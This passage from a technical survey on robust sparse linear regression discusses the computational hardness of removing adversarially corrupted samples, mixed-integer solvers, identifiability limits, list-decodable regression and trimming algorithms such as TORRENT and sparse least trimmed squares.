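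The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable. Price and colleagues use a theorem by O'Donnell, Wu and Zhou about linear equations with three unknowns each. It implies, for example, that it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which 99% of the equations can be satisfied at once from one in which at most 1% can. If each equation is treated as a sample, dropping 1% of the samples from the first kind of system allows a perfect fit to the rest. An algorithm that always found a perfect fit for such systems after dropping 90% of the samples could still tell the two kinds apart, so even this much easier task is NP-hard. Allowing an error of a million times the optimum doesn't help, because the optimum for the first kind of system is zero.

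Allowing the learner more than k features does not make the search easy either. Price and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal fit remains NP-hard when the learner may use any constant multiple of k features. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) had already allowed a multiple that grows with p, faster than any power of log p, and a substantial squared error. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm always succeeds even with both allowances and a guarantee that an exact fit with k features exists.

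### How the running time grows

Trying every way to drop q of n samples takes about n^q fits, which is feasible for q = 2 but infeasible for q = 10. The problem's NP-hardness does not determine how much work is needed when q is small, so it leaves open whether a better algorithm could reduce the exponent.

The known answers depend on a conjecture about graphs. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. According to the minimum-weight clique conjecture, finding the clique of k vertices with the smallest total weight in a graph of N vertices takes about N^k steps, essentially as long as trying every set of k vertices. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) shows that if the conjecture is true, choosing the best k of p features takes about p^k steps in the worst case when k ≥ 4, so no algorithm could do much better than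 trying every set of k features.

Price and colleagues extend this argument to dropped samples and get a lower bound of about n^(q/2) steps, under the same conjecture. Their regression has one coefficient per vertex, and each coefficient has a heavily weighted row that forces it close to zero. A coefficient can be far from zero only if the learner drops its row, so dropping q of these rows selects q vertices. The other rows include one for each pair of vertices, and the total error on them is small only if the selected vertices form a light clique. The exponent is q/2 because a graph with N vertices produces up to 2N² rows, so N^q steps correspond to roughly n^(q/2). If q = 10, doubling n multiplies this bound by 32 and the time needed to try every subset by about 1,000.

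They also give an algorithm whose exponent comes close to q/2. It assumes that dropping some q samples leaves a perfect fit. It returns q samples to drop and a vector of coefficients for which the remaining error, the square root of the sum of squares, is at most δ. The running time is of the order of

nq × (12c n‖y‖₂/δ)^((q/2)(1 + 1/(2c² − 1))),

where c ≥ 1 is a number that the analyst can choose. With c = 2 the exponent is 4q/7, and larger values bring it closer to q/2 but increase the base.

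The algorithm reduces the search by splitting the corrections into two halves. After the projection, it must find a vector z of q corrections with Az = Ay. For every set of q/2 samples, it computes Az over a fine grid of possible corrections and stores the results. For each stored vector v, it then looks for a stored vector close to Ay − v. A match supplies the other half of the corrections. For n = 100 and q = 10, the algorithm handles 75 million sets of five samples instead of 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten.

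However, the grids require a lot of computation. If δ is 1% of ‖y‖₂ and the constants are used as stated, the main factor in the running time falls below n^q only when n exceeds about 8,400. With that many samples, neither method would be practical for q = 10. The algorithm is therefore useful mainly as evidence that the exponent in the lower bound is about right.

Even that match is incomplete, because the lower bound applies to data without a perfect fit, and a perfect fit can make the search much easier. In sparse regression, if some k features fit the data exactly, the same splitting method takes about p^(k/2) steps for a fixed accuracy. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan's bound for the general problem is p^k.

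### What exact solvers manage

Software for mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can solve moderate cases exactly. Both Thompson and Insolia, Kenney and colleagues (2020, *Simultaneous Feature Selection and Outlier Detection with Optimality Guarantees*) give each feature and each sample a 0-or-1 switch. A feature's coefficient must lie between −B and B if its switch is 1, and must be zero if the switch is 0. Each sample's correction follows the same rule with a bound M. At most k feature switches and q sample switches may be 1. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes the same approach, which fits the model and flags the outliers in a single problem.

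The solver uses branch and bound. It starts by letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex and gives a lower bound on the true minimum. It then sets one switch to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and computes a new lower bound for each. If a branch's lower bound is above the error of a solution already found, the solver discards the whole branch without examining the combinations in it. The optimality gap is the difference between the best error found and the lower bound, as a percentage of the best error. A gap of zero proves the solution is optimal, while a gap of 100% means the lower bound is still zero.

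Large outliers make the lower bound weak. With fractional switches, a correction of size |z_i| needs a switch value of only |z_i|/M, so the limit on the switches allows any corrections whose sizes add up to at most qM. In the ten-sample example, the true correction has size 20, so M must be at least 20. But corrections totalling 18.2 make all ten samples fit the wrong slope of −0.83, so this slope is a perfect fit in the relaxed problem and the solver must branch to rule it out.

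Thompson tested the method on the problem size counted above: 100 samples, 10% of them corrupted, with 5 relevant features out of 500 or 1,000. In one setting, all the corrupted samples had false responses, shifted by ten noise standard deviations. In the other, half the corrupted samples had false responses and half had false values in a tenth of their features. The solver had 30 minutes per dataset. Without help, it never raised the lower bound above zero. Thompson then gave it a starting solution from a fast heuristic and set B and M to 1 or 1.5 times the largest values in that solution. The results below are averages over 30 datasets, and the times include the heuristic.

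| Corruption | Features | Bounds | Optimality gap | Proved optimal | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 500 | 1× | 0% | 100% | 0.9 |
| Responses only | 500 | 1.5× | 25.5% | 53% | 19.1 |
| Responses only | 1,000 | 1× | 0.7% | 97% | 3.7 |
| Responses only | 1,000 | 1.5× | 71.1% | 10% | 30.5 |
| Responses and features | 500 | 1× | 30.5% | 33% | 26.3 |
| Responses and features | 500 | 1.5× | 96.3% | 0% | 32.6 |
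| Responses and features | 1,000 | 1× | 68.8% | 3% | 37.3 |
| Responses and features | 1,000 | 1.5× | 100% | 0% | 37.9 |

The proofs in the table hold only within the chosen bounds. Thompson acknowledges that bounds taken from a heuristic could exclude the true optimum. The tighter bounds, which produced most of the proofs, are more likely to exclude it. Constraints that need no bounds avoid this risk, but the unaided solver was left with a gap of 100% when it used them.

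Finding a good solution was much easier than proving it optimal. The heuristic alone took between 0.5 and 7.8 minutes and found, on average, at least 4.9 of the 5 relevant features in every setting. When it used the heuristic, the solver found all five every time, even where it proved almost nothing about optimality. The outliers were large and random, though, so these results do not show how well either method would handle outliers hidden by an adversary.

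Insolia and colleagues ran simulations with up to 150 samples and 200 features, again with 10% of the samples corrupted. They gave every method the true number of outliers. In the largest case, their solver's typical prediction error on clean data was 1.84, compared with 1.81 for a fit given the relevant features and the outliers in advance, and 2.25 for a lasso with trimming. With only 50 samples and 200 features, the solver missed 11% of the relevant features on average.

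Insolia and colleagues give computing times in seconds in one place and minutes in another, so only the ratios are reliable. Going from 50 to 150 samples, and so from 5 to 15 outliers, made the solver about 40 times slower, which they attribute mainly to the number of outliers. The number of possible sets of outliers rose far more, from 2.1 million to 1.6 × 10²⁰, which shows that the solver can skip much of the search.

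Later work has improved the formulations but has not removed this obstacle. *Outlier detection in regression* (2023) develops conic quadratic formulations, which give stronger lower bounds and do not need M. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) reports that solving a mixed-integer formulation directly did not prove optimality within five minutes when there were many samples and outliers.

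### Random data can be easier

The hardness theorems concern worst-case datasets. In the exact-cover proof, even the rows that the learner should keep encode the exact-cover problem. In the usual contamination models, the clean samples are instead drawn at random from a distribution, and the adversary controls only a fraction ε of the data. Random features can make the problem easy, but a small ε alone does not, since the theorem about linear equations applies to any constant fraction of bad rows, however small.

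Price and colleagues give an example in which the features are independent Gaussians, there is no noise, and the adversary can change only the responses. If at most about √n responses are false, up to a logarithmic factor, a polynomial-time algorithm that solves n linear programs finds an exact fit with probability at least 2/3. The absolute-error regression that Karmalkar and Price analysed tolerates many more false responses under similar conditions, up to a constant fraction of the total. Some computational barriers may remain for random data when the adversary can also change features, but proving them requires different arguments from the ones above.

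Even the best-fitting subset can give the wrong support. Chen and colleagues show that this can happen with an exhaustive search over samples and features when the number of corrupted samples is of order n/k, even though the clean data are random and well behaved. Because the search minimises the error on the samples it keeps, it may keep corrupted samples that fit a false model and discard clean samples with ordinary noise. They also give an algorithm that needs much less computation and recovers the support with up to order n/(√k log p) corrupted samples, which is more than n/k once k exceeds (log p)².

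## Can the data settle which samples are clean?

A learner with unlimited computing time could check every subset of samples, but several might fit equally well. This matters more when the resulting coefficients are very different.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Suppose a learner keeps m = 80 of 100 samples, 90 of which are clean. There are about 5.7 × 10¹² ways to choose 80 of the 90 clean samples. Without noise, and with features in general position, every choice gives exactly β*; noise makes the estimates differ slightly. If five known features matter and all are independent standard Gaussians, least squares on 80 random clean samples has a typical coefficient error of 0.26σ, compared with 0.24σ for all 90. This ambiguity is harmless, but Barik and Honorio, in *Outlier-robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model Using Invexity*, do not claim a unique solution for their algorithm because,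 with r clean samples, any of "r choose m" subsets would serve.

A corrupted sample can also fit the true model exactly by chance. Nobody could tell it from a clean sample, but keeping it does no damage. A learner can therefore find β* without knowing exactly which samples are clean.

The ambiguity is harmful when another model fits a different large subset. Suppose that every feature value is +1 or −1 and the response equals feature 1. Features 1 and 2 agree in 80 of the 100 samples and differ in 20. An adversary changes the response in 10 of those 20 samples to the value of feature 2. Feature 1 now matches the response in the 80 samples and the 10 unchanged ones, while feature 2 matches it in the 80 samples and the 10 changed ones. Each model fits 90 samples perfectly, so the data cannot settle which model is correct, even if we know that exactly 10 samples are corrupted.

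### When an exact fit has only one answer

Such ties are impossible if the clean features vary enough. Suppose there is no noise, at most εn samples are corrupted, and the learner has found a k-sparse vector β′ that fits at least n − εn samples exactly.

1. At least n − εn samples are clean, and β′ misses at most εn samples in all. It therefore fits at least n − 2εn clean samples.

2. On each of those samples, ⟨x_i, β′⟩ = y_i = ⟨x_i, β*⟩. The difference h = β′ − β* therefore satisfies ⟨x_i, h⟩ = 0, which means that h is orthogonal to the row x_i.

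3. Since β′ and β* each have at most k nonzero entries, h has at most 2k.

If no nonzero 2k-sparse vector is orthogonal to n − 2εn clean rows, then h = 0, so β′ = β*. The condition does not involve the corrupted rows, so this result holds even if the adversary falsifies features as well as responses. The condition narrowly fails in the two-feature example, because the vector (1, −1) is orthogonal to the 80 rows in which the features agree, and n − 2εn is 80.

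Features from a continuous distribution, such as independent Gaussians, almost never line up like this. A nonzero 2k-sparse vector can then be orthogonal to at most 2k − 1 rows, so the answer is unique whenever

εn ≤ (n − 2k)/2.

For n = 100 and k = 5, this allows up to 45 corrupted samples, regardless of the number of features p. The bound holds for every β* at once, including values that happen to suit the adversary. If β* is fixed independently of the features, a rival with k coefficients can fit only k clean samples, and the limit rises to 47.

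Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, apply the same argument when only the responses are corrupted and the coefficients are not assumed to be sparse. For n samples and p Gaussian features, they find a sharp threshold at (n − p)/2 false responses. Up to that number, the data determine all the coefficients, and beyond it, the data are not guaranteed to reveal anything about any combination of them. With 100 samples and 60 features, the limit is 20. If we know that only k features matter, 2k replaces p, so the limit rises to 45 when k is five.

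Other tables of features allow partial answers. In the two-feature example, the 80 samples in which the features agree show that the two coefficients add up to 1, but the data do not determine how that total is divided. The learner can still predict correctly for new samples in which the two features agree. Halder and colleagues describe exactly which combinations of coefficients the data determine for any table. They also prove that it is NP-hard in general to compute these combinations, or even to decide whether all the coefficients are determined. An analyst therefore usually has to assume that the features vary enough to determine the coefficients, because no known method can check this efficiently for every table.

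The assumption matters for yes-or-no features. Suppose each feature is an independent coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the response equals feature 1. Features 1 and 2 agree in about 50 of 100 samples. The adversary replaces 25 of the other 50 with samples in which the two features still differ but the response equals feature 2. Each feature then fits 75 samples, so the limit is now a quarter of the data, even though the features are independent. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari prove in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2019) that no nonzero vector is orthogonal to more than half of all possible binary rows. With enough samples, the limit is therefore about a quarter for larger k too.

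Noise weakens these guarantees long before the limit. At 45 corrupted samples out of 100, the uniqueness argument relies on only ten of the 55 clean samples, and rival coefficients can fit whichever ten they match most closely. About 18% of standard Gaussian values lie within 0.23 of zero, so coefficients at distance 1 from β* change the prediction by less than 0.23 on about ten of the clean samples, and noise of that size would hide the difference.

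### How exhaustive search picks a wrong feature

With noise, no sparse model fits the clean samples exactly, so the natural replacement is an exhaustive search for the smallest total squared error. Chen and colleagues prove by example that this search can return the wrong support even when the learner knows the number of clean samples, r, and keeps m = r samples.

Their example has independent standard Gaussian features, k true coefficients that all equal 1, and noise with variance k. Take k = 10, with 1,000 clean samples and 200 corrupted ones. The attack works as follows:

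1. In every corrupted sample, the adversary sets the ten relevant features to 0, and sets both feature 11 and the response to 100.

2. The rival model drops feature 1 and uses feature 11 instead, with all ten coefficients equal to 1. It fits every corrupted sample exactly.

3. On a clean sample, the rival's error is the noise plus x₁ − x₁₁. Its variance is 10 + 2 = 12.

4. A model with the correct support predicts 0 for every corrupted sample, so keeping even one of them would add 100² = 10,000 to its total. Its best choice is roughly to keep the 1,000 clean samples, for a total of about 1,000 × 10 = 10,000.

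5. The rival keeps the 200 corrupted samples at no cost and 800 clean ones, for a total of about 800 × 12 = 9,600. The search therefore prefers it.

In general, this comparison favours the rival once the number of corrupted samples exceeds 2r/(k + 2). Chen and colleagues state a higher threshold of about 3r/(k + 1), or a contamination fraction of about 3/(k + 4), to leave room for random fluctuations. For k of 4 or more, the last step of their proof works only if the fluctuations are smaller than the proof allows for, but a larger sample makes them small enough. The constant 3 is best read as approximate.

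The search fails with far fewer corrupted samples in this example. The comparison above used an arbitrary 800 clean samples for the rival, but the search would choose the ones that the rival fits best. Dropping the 2.5% of Gaussian errors that are largest in absolute value removes about 17% of their sum of squares. With only 25 corrupted samples, the rival's total is about 12,000 × 0.83 = 9,960, just below the 10,000 for the correct support.

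The adversary needs so few corrupted samples because the noise is high. Noise accounts for half the variance in the clean responses, so replacing one feature raises the error variance only from 10 to 12. If the noise variance were 1, the same replacement would raise the error variance from 1 to 3, and the adversary would need about 210 corrupted samples instead of 25, for any k. The 1/k appears in the theorem because the noise is allowed to grow with k.

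The wrong answer is also close to the right one, with nine of the ten features correct. Its coefficient error is √2, or about 1.4, while β* has length 3.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.2. The mistake raises the variance of prediction errors on new samples by a fifth. The theorem is therefore about support recovery with one rule for choosing samples, and it does not show that the support is impossible to find. Ignoring constants, Chen and colleagues' simpler algorithm tolerates more corruption than this under the same noise once k exceeds (log p)², which is about 69 for 4,000 features.

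Exhaustive search compares subsets only by their errors. A rule that also checked whether the kept samples looked like clean data could reject the rival's subset, because with 200 corrupted samples, the average square of feature 11 in that subset is about 2,000, when it should be 1.

### Assuming that corrupted samples fit worse

Barik and Honorio rule out some of the ambiguity by assumption. They require a margin ρ > 0 such that, for every corrupted sample o and every clean sample c,

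(y_o − ⟨x_o, β*⟩)² − (y_c − ⟨x_c, β*⟩)² ≥ ρ.

In other words, every corrupted sample fits the true coefficients worse than every clean sample, so anyone who knew β* could separate the two groups perfectly by sorting the samples by error. Barik and Honorio consider this condition a natural definition of an outlier, since otherwise some corrupted sample would fit the true model almost as well as a clean one, or better. They acknowledge that separation becomes difficult when ρ is small.

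An adversary has no reason to leave a margin between the clean and corrupted errors. Among 1,000 clean samples with Gaussian noise, the largest error is typically about 3.4σ, so the assumption fails if any corrupted sample has a smaller error. Suppose there is one feature, equal to +1 or −1, and the adversary places 10% of the ratios y/x around 2σ above β*. About one clean sample in 20 has an error of at least 2σ, so no cutoff separates the clean samples from the corrupted ones. The corrupted samples shift the average ratio by 0.2σ.

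Corrupted samples that hide among the clean ones also do limited damage, because a sample close to the true model cannot pull an estimate far from it. Some of this damage is unavoidable. With 10% contamination and Gaussian noise, an adversary can make two slopes that are 0.28σ apart produce the same distribution of data, so even infinitely many samples would not be enough to determine which slope is correct.

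A wide margin does not guarantee the right answer either. In the attack on exhaustive search, every corrupted sample has an error of 100 under the true model β*, while the largest error on a clean sample is about 11. The search still picks the wrong feature because the margin is defined at β*, which is unknown.

Barik and Honorio describe another way an adversary can defeat their formulation. The adversary chooses a rival β′ with ‖β′‖₁ ≤ ‖β*‖₁ and generates every corrupted response from it. The clean samples can then fit β′ as poorly as the corrupted samples fit β*. If there are at least m corrupted samples, the learner can choose all m of its samples from them and return an estimate close to β′. As a remedy, Barik and Honorio suggest treating the data as a mixture of two linear models and estimating both.

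If most samples are clean, the learner can instead set m above the number of corrupted samples. A rival solution must then also fit some clean samples, and the uniqueness argument limits how many it can fit. This does not work when most samples are corrupted, because m must not exceed the number of clean samples.

### A short list when most samples are corrupted

Let α = 1 − ε be the clean share, and suppose α = 1/4. The adversary can divide the other samples into three equal groups and generate each group from its own linear model, with the same distribution of features and noise as the clean data. The data then can't show which of the four groups is clean, so no method can reliably return the true coefficients as its only answer, though a method could return four candidates.

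List-decodable regression returns a short list of coefficient vectors, at least one of which is close to β* with high probability. A list with length of order 1/α is typically enough (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*). A longer list can be acceptable if its length does not grow with the number of features.

Karmalkar and colleagues show that the adversary can make the number of models that fit αn samples exponential in p, so listing them all would not work. For example, the adversary can submit samples that each have a single nonzero feature. For each feature j, it submits αn/p samples with x_j = 1 and a response of 0, and another αn/p with x_j = 1 and a response of 1. Every coefficient vector of zeros and ones then fits αn of the false samples. With ten features this gives 1,024 candidates, and with 4,000 features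 the number of candidates has more than 1,200 digits.

Karmalkar and colleagues avoid this by using the samples as evenly as possible. Their argument, for data without noise, considers all subsets of αn samples that some linear model fits exactly:

1. Assign a probability to each of these subsets so that the samples' chances of being in a randomly drawn subset are as nearly equal as possible.

2. The clean samples must then make up at least a share α of a drawn subset on average. If their share were smaller, giving some probability to the full set of clean samples would make the use of the samples more even.

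3. If a drawn subset contains more clean rows than any nonzero vector can be orthogonal to, the model that fits it must be β*, for the same reason as in the uniqueness argument.

4. Draw several subsets and list their models. With Gaussian features, α = 0.2 and plenty of samples, their bound gives about 100 draws for a 99% chance that β* is on the list.

If every candidate model is k-sparse, step 3 needs to hold only for 2k-sparse vectors. The argument therefore extends to sparse regression if computing time is unlimited.

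The features must again vary enough, and here binary features fail completely. Let each feature be a coin flip, and let the response equal feature 1 in a random half of the samples and its opposite (1 minus feature 1) in the other half. The response is then a coin flip independent of all the features, so the data would have the same distribution if any other feature had played the role of feature 1. Half of the samples fit each of the p single-feature models, so a list shorter than p must omit some model that could be the true one. This example has no noise and k = 1, so neither sparsity nor more data would help.

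### What the list costs

Optimising over probabilities for all subsets is infeasible. Karmalkar and colleagues replace them with a pseudo-distribution, a table of averages that behaves like a probability distribution in every test that uses only low-degree polynomials. The sum-of-squares method, a form of convex optimisation, can find such a table in polynomial time when the degree is fixed. The algorithm cannot draw subsets from a table of averages, so it uses the table to compute a vote for each sample, which is the average coefficient vector over the subsets that contain that sample. It then picks on the order of 1/α samples at random, favouring those with more weight, and returns their votes as the list.

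Raghavendra and Yau (2019) independently reached a similar result in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*. The table below compares the requirements for Gaussian features when β* has length at most 1, the noise is small enough, and the aim is a coefficient error of at most 1/4. It omits constant factors, including those in the exponents. The first row describes what is possible with unlimited computing time.

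| Result | Samples | Running time | List length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | p/α³ | no efficient algorithm | 1/α |
| Karmalkar and colleagues | (p/α)^(1/α⁴) | (p/α)^(1/α⁸) | 1/α |
| Raghavendra and Yau | p^(1/α⁴) | p^(1/α⁸) × (1/α)^log(1/α) | (1/α)^log(1/α) |

Both algorithms are polynomial in p for a fixed α, but the exponents are enormous. At α = 1/4, 1/α⁴ is 256 and 1/α⁸ is 65,536. Nobody could run either algorithm on an ordinary-sized dataset with the parameters the proofs require.

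Noise also limits the accuracy of the list. Karmalkar and colleagues guarantee an error of at most σ/α plus a chosen tolerance, which is useful only if σ is much smaller than α. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that unlimited computing would not improve this much. When p is large enough, any method whose list length is polynomial in 1/α must have a worst-case error of at least a constant times

(σ/α) / √(log(1/α)),

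however many samples it has.

Their main theorem suggests that the heavy computation is also hard to avoid. It covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of bounded functions. Many standard methods can work this way, including spectral methods and many kinds of local search. To achieve an error of 1/4, such an algorithm needs an exponential number of queries, an exponentially long list, or averages so precise that estimating them would take about σp^(c/√α) samples, for some constant c. The theorem does not rule out much faster algorithms of other kinds.

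In the proof, an adversary hides the direction of β*. Among clean samples with a given response, the features look like standard Gaussians in every direction except along β*, where they are much more tightly bunched. The adversary adds false samples with the same response so that the mixture's average, average square, average cube and so on along β* match those of a standard Gaussian, up to a power that grows with 1/α. Simple averages then give almost no information about the direction. Larger responses require a higher share of false samples, but few clean samples have large responses, so the overall share stays within the adversary's limit.

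Such an adversary is harder to handle than a mixture of several linear models, where the false samples also follow linear models and so give an algorithm more structure to use. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an algorithm for mixtures of K equally common, well-separated models that needs resources growing only as K raised to a power of log K.

Later work has improved the guarantees without removing the main drawback. *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) gives an algorithm that recovers β* exactly from noise-free data, whereas earlier methods became much slower as the required accuracy increased. But its list length grows as 1/α raised to a power polynomial in 1/α. *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) covers a wider class of feature distributions and keeps the list length at order 1/α, but its running time grows even faster with 1/α than in the table.

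Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani (2025), in *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching*, claim a much faster algorithm, with a running time nearly proportional to the size of the data, plus a term of order p³/α. They also claim that its error tends to zero as n grows. The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because for Gaussian features and noisy responses this second claim contradicts the lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which does not depend on n.

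None of these regression algorithms uses sparsity to reduce the number of samples it needs. The closest sparse result, *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (2022), gives an efficient algorithm for a simpler problem, estimating a mean vector with at most k nonzero entries.

The problem can be easier when samples come in groups. In crowdsourcing, for example, each worker might contribute several samples, and all of an honest worker's samples follow the true model. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) studies this setting, where a share α of the groups is clean. For ungrouped samples, *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) still describes the exponential dependence on 1/α as necessary for statistical query algorithms.

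### Choosing from the list with trusted samples

A few samples known to be clean can identify the right candidate on the list. They can be far too few to estimate β* on their own, because they only have to rule out the other candidates. Researchers call this semi-verified learning. Raghavendra and Yau note that earlier work had shown it to be equivalent to list-decodable learning, meaning that a method for either problem can be converted into a method for the other.

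The simplest rule is to choose the candidate with the smallest total squared error on the trusted samples. Suppose that the features are independent standard Gaussians, the noise is Gaussian, and β* itself is on the list. With t trusted samples, the probability that a rival at distance D from β* fits them better is at most

½ (1 + D²/(4σ²))^(−t/2).

If one of the 100 candidates on a list is β* and the other 99 are all at least 2σ from it, 25 trusted samples keep the risk of a wrong choice below 1%. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the list length and does not depend on p. By comparison, Wainwright's formula gives about 177 clean samples for the lasso to find 10 relevant features among 4,000. In practice, even the best candidate may be off by about σ/α, and choosing it does not remove that error.

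Trusted samples can also settle cases where the list would have to be very long. In the coin-flip example, each trusted sample rules out any given wrong feature with probability one half. With 4,000 features, 19 trusted samples rule out all the wrong ones with probability above 99%.

Choosing which samples to verify can reduce the number needed. In the earlier example with two features that agree in 80 of 100 samples, verifying a sample in which they agree doesn't show which one matters. An analyst who verified samples at random would need 13 to have a 95% chance of including one in which the features differ. An analyst who can choose individual records needs to verify only one of the 20 in which the two models make different predictions.

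## Can trimming find a clean subset efficiently?

An analyst with no trusted samples can still try trimming, which repeatedly fits a model and discards the samples with the largest errors. Each round is fast. If the features are genuine and few enough responses are false, trimming provably finds the true coefficients. If the adversary can also change features, trimming can stop at a wrong subset, and the guarantees that rule this out assume limits on what the adversary can do.

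### The trimming loop

Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse Least Trimmed Squares Regression for Analyzing High-Dimensional Large Data Sets*, added a lasso penalty to Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares. Their method, sparse least trimmed squares, chooses β to minimise

(1/2m) Σ_{i=1}^{m} r²_(i)(β) + λ‖β‖₁,

where r²_(1)(β) ≤ … ≤ r²_(n)(β) are the squared errors of all n samples in increasing order. Only the m smallest count. The algorithm starts from some subset of m samples and repeats two steps:

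1. Fit a lasso to the current subset.
2. Replace the subset with the m samples that have the smallest squared errors under this fit.

Neither step can raise the objective, because the first finds the best coefficients for the current subset and the second finds the best subset for the current coefficients. There are finitely many subsets, so the loop eventually stops improving. The final subset and coefficients are each optimal given the other, but a different pair may give a much lower objective.

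The ten-sample example shows how this happens. With the corrupted sample at (10, −10) and m = 9, least squares on all ten samples gives a slope of −0.83, and the loop drops a clean sample. The new slope is (8 − 100)/(8 + 100), or about −0.85. The corrupted sample has a residual of 1.48 in absolute value, compared with 1.85 for every clean sample, so it stays and the slope no longer changes. The total squared error on the kept samples is 29.6, while fitting the nine clean samples would give zero error.

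If the loop instead starts at a slope of zero, its predictions are off by 1 on the clean samples and by 10 on the corrupted one, so it drops the corrupted sample and finds the correct slope in one step. Only starting slopes between about −1.22 and −0.82 lead to the wrong answer, and the least-squares slope is just inside that range.

This suggests starting from many random subsets and keeping the best result. With 10% contamination, three random samples are all clean 73% of the time, but three samples provide little information about which of 4,000 features matter. A random subset of 177, the number Wainwright's formula requires for ten relevant features, is entirely clean about eight times in a billion. A starting subset can lead to the right answer without being entirely clean, but nothing guarantees that a practical number of restarts will include a good enough one.

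Alfons and colleagues also derived the method's breakdown point, the share of samples an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Suppose that at least m samples are clean. Setting all coefficients to zero gives an objective of at most C, where C is half the average squared response over m clean samples. The optimal estimate's objective is therefore also at most C, so ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ C/λ, whatever the corrupted samples contain. The Huber lasso has no such guarantee when features can be corrupted. But the guarantee is weak, because a method that always returned zero would also satisfy it. It limits the size of the estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is close to β* or uses the right features.

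### Why genuine features make trimming work

When Legendre published least squares in 1805, he also recommended trimming, which meant rejecting equations whose errors seemed too large and solving again with the rest. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) knew of no rigorous finite-sample analysis of this procedure before their own in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*. Their algorithm, TORRENT, starts with least squares on all n samples, keeps the m = n − q samples with the smallest errors, and repeats. The adversary may choose which responses to falsify after seeing all the data and β*, but can't change the features. The basic theorem assumes that the clean responses contain no noise and that q is at least the number of false responses.

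Two properties of the features determine whether this works. Let Λ be the largest value of Σ⟨x_i, u⟩² over all sets of q samples and all unit vectors u, and let μ be the smallest value over all sets of m samples and all unit vectors u. Let c_i be the amount the adversary added to response i.

1. Let c be the square root of the sum of c_i² over the current subset. When TORRENT fits this subset, the false responses move the estimate away from β* by at most (√Λ/μ)c.

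2. Let h be the resulting coefficient error. A clean sample now has an error of |⟨x_i, h⟩|. Each corrupted sample that survives the next selection takes the place of a clean sample whose error is at least as large. The square root of the survivors' summed squared errors is therefore at most √Λ‖h‖₂.

3. A survivor's c_i equals its error plus ⟨x_i, h⟩, and the second part adds at most another √Λ‖h‖₂. The corruption left in the new subset is therefore at most 2√Λ‖h‖₂, which is at most (2Λ/μ)c.

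If 2Λ < μ, the remaining corruption shrinks by a constant factor every round and the estimate converges to β*. Bhatia and colleagues state a slightly stricter condition, (1 + √2)Λ < μ.

When the tenth sample in the example has a genuine feature value of 1 and a false response of −17.3, Λ is 1 and μ is 9, so the condition holds easily. TORRENT drops the false sample after the first fit and returns a slope of exactly 1.

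For independent standard Gaussian features and a large number of samples, the stated condition holds up to a contamination of about 5.4%. At that point, the 5.4% of samples with the largest ⟨x_i, u⟩² account for 29% of the total, and 2.41 × 29% is just under the remaining 71%. Absolute-error regression tolerates 23.9% in the same setting. The algorithm seems to perform much better than its theorem guarantees. In an experiment with 50,000 features and about 40% false responses, a variant of TORRENT had lower error than the best solver for absolute-error methods and was more than 20 times faster.

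The basic version needs more samples than features, on the order of p log p. For sparse regression, TORRENT-HD replaces least squares with iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the squared error and then sets all but the largest coefficients to zero. With well-behaved random features, it needs on the order of k log p samples, tolerates some constant fraction of false responses and converges as fast as the basic version. In *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Generalized Linear Model*, Awasthi, Das and colleagues (2022) extend trimming to models for counts and proportions and prove that repeated trimming comes close to the minimax error when only the responses are false.

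The algebra in these steps still holds when features are false, because any false sample (x′, y′) has the same form as a genuine one with an error c added to its response, where y′ = ⟨x′, β*⟩ + c. But Λ now depends on feature values that the adversary chooses. In the original ten-sample example, the corrupted row alone raises Λ to 100 while μ stays at 9, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Guarantees for wherever the loop stops

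Yang, Lozano and Aravkin (2018), in *A general family of trimmed estimators for robust high-dimensional data analysis*, accept that trimming may not find the best subset and ask how bad the result can be. Their bound covers any pair of coefficients and weights at which the coefficients are a local minimum for the chosen samples and the samples are the best choice for those coefficients. With Gaussian features and m equal to the number of clean samples, the coefficient error is at most a constant times

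√(k log p / m) + √(εn log p / m).

The first term is the usual lasso rate. The second is of order √(ε log p) when ε is fixed, which is much larger than the ε log n term that Dalalyan and Thompson proved for the Huber lasso when only the responses are corrupted.

The constant in front of the bound depends on the largest squared corruption, multiplied by the number of corrupted samples and divided by m. Yang and colleagues require this quantity to stay bounded, and acknowledge in a footnote that an adversary could otherwise construct a wrong local minimum. When features are also false, the constant grows with the size of the false rows too. In the ten-sample example, the corrupted response is 20 away from the true model's prediction, so the quantity is 400/9, or about 44, even though the data have no noise. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only against moderate corruption, though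 Yang and colleagues say the method easily detects large random errors in practice.

The algorithm also saves computation by taking a single gradient step after each change of subset, rather than fitting a complete lasso, before selecting the samples again. Under mild conditions, the selected subset stops changing after finitely many steps, and the rest of the computation is an ordinary lasso on that subset.

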